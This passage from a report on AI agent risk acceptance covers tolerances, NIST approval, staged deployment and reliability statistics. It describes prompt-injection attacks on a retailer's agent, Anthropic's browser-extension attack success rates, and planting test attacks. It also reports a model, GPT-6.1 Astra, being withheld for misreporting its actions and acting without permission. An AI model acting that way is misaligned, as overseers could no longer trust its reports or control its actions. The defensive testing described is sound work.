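The retailer's directors have agreed to tolerate an expected loss of £150,000 a year from the agent. The midpoint of the range, £135,000, is below that limit, but the top is above it.

The true range is probably wider, because this one takes the 520 hostile emails a year as given.

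### Setting the tolerance

The directors should set the tolerance before they see the estimate. If they had seen £186,000 first, they could have chosen £190,000 and approved the agent without anyone making it safer.

They also need to say whether the limit applies to an average year or a bad one, so that directors who take it as a ceiling aren't surprised by a loss the estimate allowed for. If both controls perform at the middle of their ranges, the retailer would expect about five disclosures and £30,000 of false refunds a year, for a total loss of roughly £132,000. But in about one year in four, it would have seven or more disclosures and lose more than £150,000.

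A limit in pounds can also overlook harm to people outside the company. If the £20,000 average cost of a disclosure includes only what the retailer pays, it leaves out some of the harm to a customer whose address has reached a stranger. The retailer could add a separate limit on the number of disclosures, which would count each one even if it cost the retailer little.

Security staff and directors may disagree about how much AI risk to accept. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives in six countries, 31% felt fully aligned with their senior leadership and board on acceptable AI risk. The figure was 12% in the United States, but that represents roughly five of about 43 respondents. Okta presents better governance as the remedy, and it sells software for managing identities and access, including those of AI agents.

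"Fully aligned" is also a demanding standard, so the other 69% may include many executives who mostly agree with their boards. The survey didn't ask the boards. Even so, a security chief probably shouldn't assume that the directors agree with them about how much risk is tolerable. A written limit would at least expose any disagreement before launch.

### How NIST organises the decision

US federal agencies follow a procedure for accepting risk in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. It has a senior manager, the authorising official, make the decision. In outline:

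1. The system's owner hands over a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings, and a plan for correcting known weaknesses.
2. The official works out the risk with the heads of security and privacy, taking the organisation's tolerance into account.
3. The official decides which risks the team must reduce and which to accept. If the team fixes something, assessors test it again and add their findings without changing the original results. Accepted weaknesses stay in the report, and staff monitor them for changes.
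4. The official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, after consulting whoever oversees risk across the organisation.
5. The official reports the decision, so that senior managers can consider it alongside the organisation's other risks.

The official may delegate much of the analysis to a representative, but not the decision to accept the risk. This matters for AI agents because many teams have unclear ownership. An engineer who launches an agent because nobody objected has accepted a risk for the whole company, probably without the authority to do it.

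Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and that the security chief should be responsible for limiting what the agent can reach and for how quickly staff can stop it. He added that Britain's senior managers regime for financial firms and APRA, an Australian financial regulator, expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

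The business leader wants the agent to launch, and so may accept too much risk. NIST's procedure reduces this problem by requiring consultation and reporting, but doesn't remove it. The retailer could have its head of customer service accept the risk and its finance director confirm that the estimate is within the tolerance.

An approval under the procedure specifies terms and conditions, an end date, and any events that should trigger a review. An organisation can replace the end date with regular reviews once its monitoring is good enough, but only after a complete initial assessment. The official can refuse approval if the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately. If the system is already running, it then has to stop. The official can also withdraw an approval if the owner breaks its conditions, for example by letting the monitoring lapse.

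NIST has a related procedure for organisations that use someone else's system. The customer can rely on the provider's assessment, but it has to check how old the assessment is and whether the provider assessed the system in a similar setting, and it remains responsible for its own risk. An assessment of last year's model in a coding tool, for example, would be of little use to the retailer. Because the retailer rents its model, it should also ask the supplier for advance notice of any replacement.

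### Three possible decisions

The retailer's authorising official could accept the risk on the midpoint, refuse, or approve the agent for half the emails.

| Decision | Expected annual loss from the agent | Compared with £150,000 | Work given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at full volume | £84,000–£186,000 | Midpoint is £15,000 below, top is £36,000 above | None |
| Refuse | None | Below | All |
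| Accept at half volume | £42,000–£93,000 | Whole range is below | Half |

If an organisation accepts the risk because the midpoint is within the tolerance, there is still about a 35% chance that the true expected loss is above the tolerance, assuming every value in the range is equally likely. The midpoint also depends on the controls acting independently. If they overlapped completely, so that only the stronger control reduced each loss, the losses remaining at the low ends would be £160,000 from disclosures and £60,000 from false refunds, or £220,000 in total.

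Refusing removes the agent's losses but not all the losses from hostile email, because employees would answer the emails instead, and some employees would also pay false refunds or give details to an impostor. The official should therefore compare the agent with the way the company would otherwise do the work. If employees already lost the company £100,000 a year on the same emails, refusing would save much less than the table suggests.

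The half-volume decision is the most robust. Even if the controls overlapped completely and each performed at the low end of its range, the expected loss would be £110,000. But the controls still cost £120,000, so their cost per email doubles from about 23p to 46p.

Halving the volume only halves the loss if it also halves the number of hostile emails the agent reads. The retailer could send each incoming email to the agent or an employee at random. But an attacker who got no refund could simply write again, so the official should make the approval depend on the number of hostile emails as well as the total. The record might look like this:

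| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may operate at half volume |
| Residual risk | £42,000–£93,000 a year if the controls act independently, up to £110,000 if they overlap |
| Tolerance | £150,000 expected loss a year, set by the directors |
| Accepted by | Head of customer service |
| Conditions | At most 5,000 emails a week, permission limits and logging always on, staff able to stop the agent within ten minutes |
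| Expires | After six months |
| Reopened by | A new model, a new tool or data source, three disclosures in a quarter, or a rise in hostile emails |

Many companies would struggle to meet the ten-minute condition. In the survey by Okta, only 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes.

The retailer can check that its triggers won't go off constantly. At the top of the residual range, the agent would disclose records about 0.9 times a quarter. Three or more disclosures would then occur by chance in about 6% of quarters, so three would be a good reason to doubt the estimate. The expiry date prevents the approval from continuing simply because nobody has looked at it. Six months would probably bring only one or two disclosures, too few to narrow the range much.

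### As low as reasonably practicable

An organisation that meets a risk tolerance may still have to reduce the risk further. British health and safety law generally requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

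ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. It might require a control that costs twice what it saves, even though that control would fail the retailer's ranking. The law wouldn't apply the test to false refunds, but the retailer could still use it to decide whether to do more than its tolerance requires.

For familiar hazards, an employer can usually meet the test by following established good practice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects more formal methods, including cost-benefit analysis, when the situation is new or complex, but nobody knows a control's benefit in those situations.

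Suppose the retailer keeps the agent at full volume and considers adding the input filter for £60,000 a year. If the filter works independently, it could reduce the remaining loss by between £16,800 and £167,400. It would cost 3.6 times its benefit at the low end of that range and about a third of its benefit at the high end.

The courts have not fixed a ratio for gross disproportion. If the retailer uses a ratio of three, it should buy the filter unless the saving would be less than £20,000. Nearly the whole range of possible savings is above that, which favours buying. Human approval is harder to judge because it would cost £70,000, and the break-even saving of about £23,300 falls within the possible range of £4,000 to £33,600.

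An employer can resolve such cases by writing down the break-even figure and testing whether the control reaches it. Approval by employees would have to prevent about £23,300 of the remaining refund loss, and the retailer can test that with made-up claims. This approach is better than giving the employer the burden of proof, which would force the retailer to install approval because it can't show that the benefit is too small. Applied consistently, that rule would require almost any control whose benefit was uncertain enough, and would favour suppliers who had never tested their products.

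### How AI developers accept risk

Companies that build the most capable models face the same decision, but the possible harms are much larger and there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on them. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks these developers to define their acceptance criteria in advance, using measurable tiers of risk, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

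Signatories must also leave a safety margin between the risk they estimate and the risk they accept. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate a model, improvements after the tests, and uncertainty about safeguards, such as the chance that attackers will get around them. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. If the retailer chose 20%, it would compare its estimate with £120,000 instead of £150,000, and the full-volume midpoint of £135,000 would be too high.

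Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For "Critical" capability, this condition also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These roles resemble NIST's, but deciding whether risks are "sufficiently minimized" takes far more judgement than applying a limit of £150,000.

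OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under California's law on frontier AI or the EU's rules for models with systemic risk.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a substantial revision, took effect in February 2026. It relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its models and explains how its safeguards address them. Readers of these reports can examine Anthropic's reasons for accepting a risk as well as its decision.

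Some developers want to go further and write safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The retailer might argue in its safety case that the agent can't open other customers' records, and support this with tests of the agent's account permissions. It would also have to state the assumption that the agent has no other route to the records, which would give a reviewer a specific assumption to challenge.

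On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The retailer could copy several features of the proposed procedure, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be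 ready to pause every affected run immediately.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines left out deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before its release to customers.

OpenAI has also attached conditions to continuing its work and reopened earlier decisions. OpenAI says it kept many workloads involving its GPT-6 Astra model paused until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case in which employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use.

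### Refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In comments to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model had become worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

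Both faults make a model's other risks harder to accept. For example, the retailer would find it harder to reverse a false refund if the agent reported that it had never paid one. The retailer could still rely on a log that the agent can't edit.

Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which is easier than measuring risk against an absolute limit. A developer can find that a new model deceives users more often than the old one without knowing how much harm the deception will cause. But the comparison treats the old model's level of risk as acceptable.

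The refusal resembles a denial under NIST's procedure, because OpenAI hoped to correct the problems by training the same base model further. The refusal is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would refuse a model customers wanted, because chief executive Sam Altman said this one would not have been good for users. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so skipping its successor probably cost the company less than it would have with nothing new to sell.

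### Developers as judges of their own risk

At each of these companies, the people who accept the risk work for the organisation that profits from the model, and they can rewrite the rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' published policies and finds conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate, as well as provisions that let developers update the policies as they learn more. Updating the policies makes sense when the evidence is changing, but it also lets a company relax a limit it is about to exceed.

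Anthropic's version 3 removed a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both companies defend this flexibility by pointing to competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its competitor's. The argument has some force, because one company's pause doesn't stop the others. But it makes acceptable risk depend on what competitors do, even though a rival's release of a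 similar model doesn't make a company's own model less dangerous.

Another reply is that developers want outside rules. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has also argued for international standards that define good evidence and set a minimum rigour for safeguards. Until such rules exist, these stated preferences don't constrain OpenAI's decisions.

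Outside judges might not solve the problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a system in which independent auditors could stop a company until it made a convincing safety case. He argues that nobody yet knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis, under strong pressure to let development continue, so they could end up approving dangerous work.

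I find this more persuasive for the most capable models than for the retailer. An auditor can check which records an agent's account opens, and can see that £186,000 is more than £150,000. An auditor has no comparable way to check whether a very capable model would behave well in untested situations. Even so, a written case gives critics claims to dispute, unlike an unexplained approval.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes a more general defence by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small" through the right choices. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. They disagree about how far operational care can reduce the risk, and models that don't exist yet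 have no track record that could settle the question.

When a company accepts a risk, people outside it also bear some of that risk. In his post on GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggests that some expected damage from training could be acceptable if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it and did. He doesn't extend this to damage with no upper limit, which no company could promise to cover.

### Insuring what remains

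An organisation can insure against part of its residual loss, but premiums are hard to set because there have been few AI claims.

Suppose an insurer offered to cover all the retailer's losses at full volume. To be safe, it might base the premium on the top of the range and add 25% for expenses and profit, charging £232,500. A retailer that expected to lose £135,000 would be paying £97,500 more than its expected losses in exchange for certainty. It would do better to bear the routine false refunds itself and insure against an unusually large disclosure. The insurer could limit its exposure by capping the payout and making the retailer pay the first part of each claim.

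Other insurers exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A retailer should therefore check its existing policies before it accepts a risk. If it expects its insurer to pay half the cost of each disclosure but the policy excludes AI, it will pay twice what it expected.

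In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by Armilla, specifically for losses from AI tools that malfunction. It pays when a tool performs worse than the insurer expected at the start, so the insurer can price the risk of a decline from a tested level without knowing how often AI fails in general. But an agent that had disclosed twenty records a year from the start might not have declined, so the retailer would need to check whether such a policy covered its largest loss.

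Insurance also does not help a customer whose address has reached a stranger, except by helping the retailer afford compensation. The retailer should record the expected loss before and after insurance, because insurance can bring the retailer's costs within the tolerance without reducing the number of disclosures.

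## Deploying in stages to build the missing record

The retailer's approval to run its agent at half volume expires after six months. Whoever renews it will want better evidence than the first official had, and the retailer can spend those months collecting it. In a staged deployment, an organisation gives a system more users, permissions or autonomy step by step, with a condition to meet before each step. A failure in an early stage usually does less damage than the same failure at full scale, and staff learn how often failures happen.

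### Four stages for the retailer's agent

The table shows one possible plan, with invented thresholds. Planted attacks are hostile emails that the retailer's own testers send. The retailer should write down its thresholds before each stage begins, because a team that has spent months on an agent will be tempted to interpret a poor result generously.

| Stage | What it measures | Move on when | Go back when |
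|---|---|---|---|
| Log-only mode: employees answer every email, while the filter and the agent record what they would have done | False alarms, missed attacks, normal behaviour | After 30 days, the filter has flagged under 1% of genuine emails and at least 60% of planted attacks | The log has gaps, so the 30 days start again |
| Small group: the agent answers 500 general questions a week | Ordinary mistakes and complaints | Employees who check the replies would have sent 98% of them | More than 5% of a week's replies are wrong |
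| Limited permissions: the agent reads up to 5,000 emails a week and opens the records that its limits allow, but employees pay the refunds | Disclosures | None of 300 planted attacks obtains a record | The agent opens a record that the limits should have blocked, or discloses three in a quarter |
| Wider autonomy: the agent pays small refunds itself, under a daily cap | False refunds, and how many of them staff catch | Staff catch 80% of planted false refunds within a day, and the official signs a new approval | Unrecovered false refunds exceed £3,000 in a month |

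In log-only mode, the retailer can count the filter's false alarms before they affect any customers. At 10,000 emails a week, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% would hold back about 100 genuine ones. The log also shows what the agent normally does, which staff need to know to recognise unusual behaviour. Specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour, starting with the riskiest agents (Help Net Security, *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, 2026).

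The drawback is that the riskiest agents are running during that month. A control in log-only mode doesn't stop anything, so something else has to provide protection. At the retailer, employees do all the work until the month ends.

The small group will mostly reveal ordinary mistakes. Only one email in a thousand is hostile, so 500 emails a week would include about one attack a fortnight. If the retailer chose loyal customers who had volunteered, there might be none.

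The third stage increases the number of emails and expands the agent's permissions. The retailer should grant the permissions first and add the emails later, so that it can tell which change was responsible if disclosures begin. The fourth stage follows another recommendation in the same guidance, which is to let low-impact actions run unattended when the model's confidence is high, but send high-impact ones to a person regardless of confidence.

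Mondaq's *Contracting For Effective Agentic AI Pilots* advises companies to separate problems that a supplier can fix and retest from events that pause or end a pilot. A wrong delivery date is the first kind. If the agent opens a record that the database should have refused, one case is enough reason to return to an earlier stage, because the control isn't working as designed. Refund losses need a higher threshold because the retailer expects some. It estimated up to £1,750 a month at half volume, so losses of £3,000 in a month would be a good reason to doubt the estimate.

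### A staged release with published measurements

Anthropic used a staged release for Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its Claude models read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, describes the first stage outside the company, a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. Users chose which sites Claude could reach, and by default Claude asked before buying anything, publishing anything or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site, including financial services, and looked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or sensitive.

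Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios against the extension in autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for fewer confirmations. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Before widening access, Anthropic wanted to study more kinds of attack and get the rates "much closer to zero", but it didn't give a number.

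In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. It had tested the old and new safeguards against an automated attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | No added safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These results separate the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards. With the old safeguards, switching to the newer model reduced the success rate from 10.7% to 7.6%. Keeping the older model and switching to the new safeguards reduced it from 10.7% to 2.0%. The 11.2% from August came from a different test, so the difference between it and 1.4% doesn't measure progress.

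All of these figures come from attacks that Anthropic staged. Anthropic started the pilot partly because internal tests can't reproduce how people browse, but neither announcement includes how many real attacks the pilot users encountered or how many succeeded. Outsiders can see that the safeguards improved between the stages, but not how much the 1,000 users contributed to the improvement.

The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without completely reliable protection was a good idea. Anthropic didn't recommend autonomous mode, so most users probably had more protection than the figure implies. But even 1.4% would be too high for many uses. At that rate, about seven of the retailer's 520 attacks a year would succeed. Anthropic also describes a 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

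### What three quiet weeks prove

Suppose the retailer's agent runs at full volume for three weeks and nobody records a failure. The failure rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on it.

1. Let p be the chance that one trial ends in failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
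3. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Therefore p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the retailer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure by now. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n.

The result depends heavily on what the retailer counts as a trial.

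| Trial | Number in three weeks | 95% upper bound on failures | Failure-free time needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any email | 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | About 5 hours |
| Any attack | 30 | About 10% | 30 weeks |
| An attack that seeks customer records | About 1 | 95% | 15 years |

The bounds in the first two rows both allow 52 failures a year, which is one in 10,000 of the 520,000 emails and 10% of the 520 attacks. A supplier that quotes the per-email figure is being accurate, but most of those emails contain no attack for the agent to resist.

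The last row matters most to the retailer because disclosures are its larger loss. It expects only 20 attempts on customer records a year, so three weeks without a disclosure would provide almost no evidence about them. At half volume, gathering the same evidence takes twice as long. By the time the six-month approval expired, the agent would have faced about 130 attacks of all kinds, and if none had succeeded, the bound would be 2.3%.

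A record with one failure is still useful. The bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need about 470 attacks instead of 300 to get it below 1%. The retailer should include the failure in the count rather than restart from zero.

### Planting attacks to speed up the record

The retailer can send its own attacks instead of waiting for real attackers to write. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, shows how much time this can save. They calculated how long it would take to show that a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing. A system that receives one input a month would need 16 days, because testers can supply inputs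 much faster than the system would receive them in use.

Butler and Finelli excluded such slow systems because they were studying software that responds in real time. But the retailer's agent is a slow system with respect to attacks. It faces ten attacks a week, and testers could probably run 300 against it in a day or two.

The testers should create fictional customers and write attacks that target those customers' records, so that a successful attack harms nobody. They should mix the attacks into the normal queue, as with the made-up refund claims. They should also vary the wording, the aim and where the attack is hidden, because 300 copies of one email are closer to one trial than to 300. Anthropic reports that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems, so people should write at least some of the attacks.

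If the agent resists all 300 planted attacks, the 1% bound applies only to attacks like those. The retailer also has to be sure it would notice if an attack succeeded. Looking back at their earlier work on software safety in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubt has moved to the testing equipment and the method for deciding whether each result is correct. If the retailer's test program searched only the text of the agent's replies for fictional addresses, it would miss one in an attachment.

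### What makes the bound wrong

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, and that someone sees every failure. Real deployments can break all of these assumptions.

If staff notice only a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If they notice half, 30 attacks with no recorded failure give a bound of 20%. The retailer can estimate d by planting false refunds and measuring the proportion that staff catch. Its estimate for full volume allows for unrecovered refund losses of £20,000 to £42,000 a year, or two to four false refunds a week. Three weeks with none on record would therefore probably mean that staff had missed them.

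Attacks often arrive in groups. Suppose the 30 attacks came from three senders who each sent the same text ten times. The retailer would then have seen only three independent trials, and the bound would be 63%. With so few trials, 3/n is too rough and the full formula is needed.

Controls that share mistakes can also look independent for a long time. Butler and Finelli imagine a system that runs three versions of a program and fails only if two versions fail together. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, the system would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If shared mistakes made two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a team could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it happen. The team might then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

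A new model version changes the failure rate, possibly for the worse. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. The paper also gives a formula for the chance that a method will succeed next time if it has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a retailer whose supplier has replaced the model three times without trouble should put the chance of a fourth trouble-free replacement at about 80%. The retailer would be wise to repeat the 300 planted attacks before the new model reads any real email.

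Attackers change as well. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that Google found 32% more malicious prompt injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. It adds that the best-known attacks on agents are still research demonstrations, so a low rate of incidents in this period may not continue. If the retailer's refund agent became known as an easy target, the next 30 attacks on it could be very different from the last 30.

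### Limits that older safety fields found

Engineers have long faced the problem of proving that a system rarely fails. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the equation behind the rule of three to driverless cars. Crashes in the US were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

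Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. To estimate a rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 failures. For deaths, that would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the retailer's two controls performed at their midpoints, its agent would make about five disclosures a year, so measuring the disclosure rate that precisely would take 19 years, or longer if the agent were safer.

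It takes less driving to demonstrate safety against more common harms. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million failure-free miles could demonstrate an acceptable rate of injuries or crashes, and later results are consistent with this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in June 2026 that its cars had been in 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. But it also estimated that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. Human drivers would have had roughly a 30% chance of avoiding such crashes entirely, so the Atlanta data alone can't show much about the worst harm.

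Waymo's record across five cities is stronger. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers. The figures have been peer reviewed, but they cover only city streets that Waymo had already mapped. Waymo built this record gradually. IIHS, an insurer-funded American road-safety institute, reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

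Nobody can calculate such rates for most of Waymo's competitors, because they publish little or no mileage. Incident counts can't replace mileage data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported driverless-car incidents rose very slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell, although neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The retailer's log should therefore count the emails the agent reads and the attacks staff identify, as well as the failures.

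Littlewood and Strigini explain why continued testing brings smaller and smaller gains. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so a team removes them early and is left with the rare ones. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The retailer's small-group stage can therefore be short and still catch the worst of the ordinary mistakes, but a much longer stage may add little.

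Littlewood and Strigini also point out that, for an observer who starts with no other knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again before its first failure. After three weeks without a failure, the retailer would have even odds of three more. Anyone who wants much greater confidence needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the permission limits.

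Some suppliers present a component's past use as evidence that it is safe. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows this kind of argument, called "proven in use". The argument is weaker the less the new use resembles the old one, and a supplier may have a clean record only because its customers rarely report failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A supplier that called its email filter "proven in use" would have to show that the same version had handled similar attacks for customers who checked what got through.

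One way around the problem is to avoid needing a very reliable program. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

### The dispute over learning by deployment

Some people argue that organisations should deploy early because they can only learn which controls matter once the system is in use. Anthropic made this argument for its browser pilot, pointing out that attackers constantly invent new methods and nobody can fully predict what users will ask for. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* supports the argument. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare 500 scenarios and found that putting driverless cars on the road sooner, so that they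 improve faster, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time.

That conclusion depends on how dangerous the alternative is. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, human drivers were killing about 32,000 people a year in the United States, so many people would die during each year of waiting for better cars. The retailer has no comparable reason to hurry, because its employees can keep answering the emails.

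Critics object that learning from failure is a bad plan when a single failure is irreversible or harms outsiders. Starting small reduces the number of people harmed but not the harm to each of them. The people in Anthropic's pilot had volunteered and could withdraw Claude's access to a site, whereas the retailer's customers haven't volunteered. A customer whose address reaches a stranger isn't helped when the retailer later improves its filter.

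Tests away from the public can also find more than supporters of early deployment sometimes suggest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, examined Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had only six of the 14 driving abilities they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known it couldn't handle. But a system that passed such tests might still have rare faults that only a very long record could reveal.

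Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems will go into use before anyone can show that they are safe enough. In 2011, they described three options: deploying with limited confidence, not deploying, or openly setting a lower requirement for the first part of a system's life. They regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

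Governments face a version of this choice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. An organisation choosing controls can also act too early, for example by keeping a filter for years because it did well in its first month. But it can avoid the harm of waiting by leaving its own agent switched off, an option governments often don't have.

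The retailer can treat the agent's two risks differently. It can learn about false refunds from real use, because it pays for most of them itself, recovers some of the money, and can cap the total. It should learn about disclosures by testing with fictional customers for as long as possible, and give the agent access to real records only when the planted attacks no longer succeed.

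## Changing the ranking after experience and incidents

As the retailer moves through its stages, it counts attacks, failures and false alarms, and can replace some of its guesses with these counts. Other organisations have had to revise their views of familiar controls in the same way, sometimes substantially.

### Security keys and phishing training

Some forms of multi-factor authentication turned out to be stronger than others. A user can type a text-message code into a fake site, but a security key responds only to the genuine one. The key is a small device that the user plugs in or taps. Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki of Google compared the two methods in *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019). Text-message codes stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to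 targeted phishing during the study.

Google also required keys for its own staff of more than 85,000, and said in 2018 that it had confirmed no account takeovers since. Because the keys were mandatory, the result can't be due to unusually careful people choosing to use them. But Google had no comparison group, and it sells security keys. The difference between codes and keys may help explain why multi-factor authentication ranked last in Marsh's comparison, since a company using either could claim to have it.

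Phishing training looked less effective once researchers compared trained employees with a control group. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of several kinds of training, which appeared when someone clicked on a fake link. On average, trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Whether employees had recently taken the annual security course made no significant difference.

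Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, so the study is evidence against training as employers usually deliver it. A course that held people's attention might work better. An employer that tracked only completion rates would not have found the problem.

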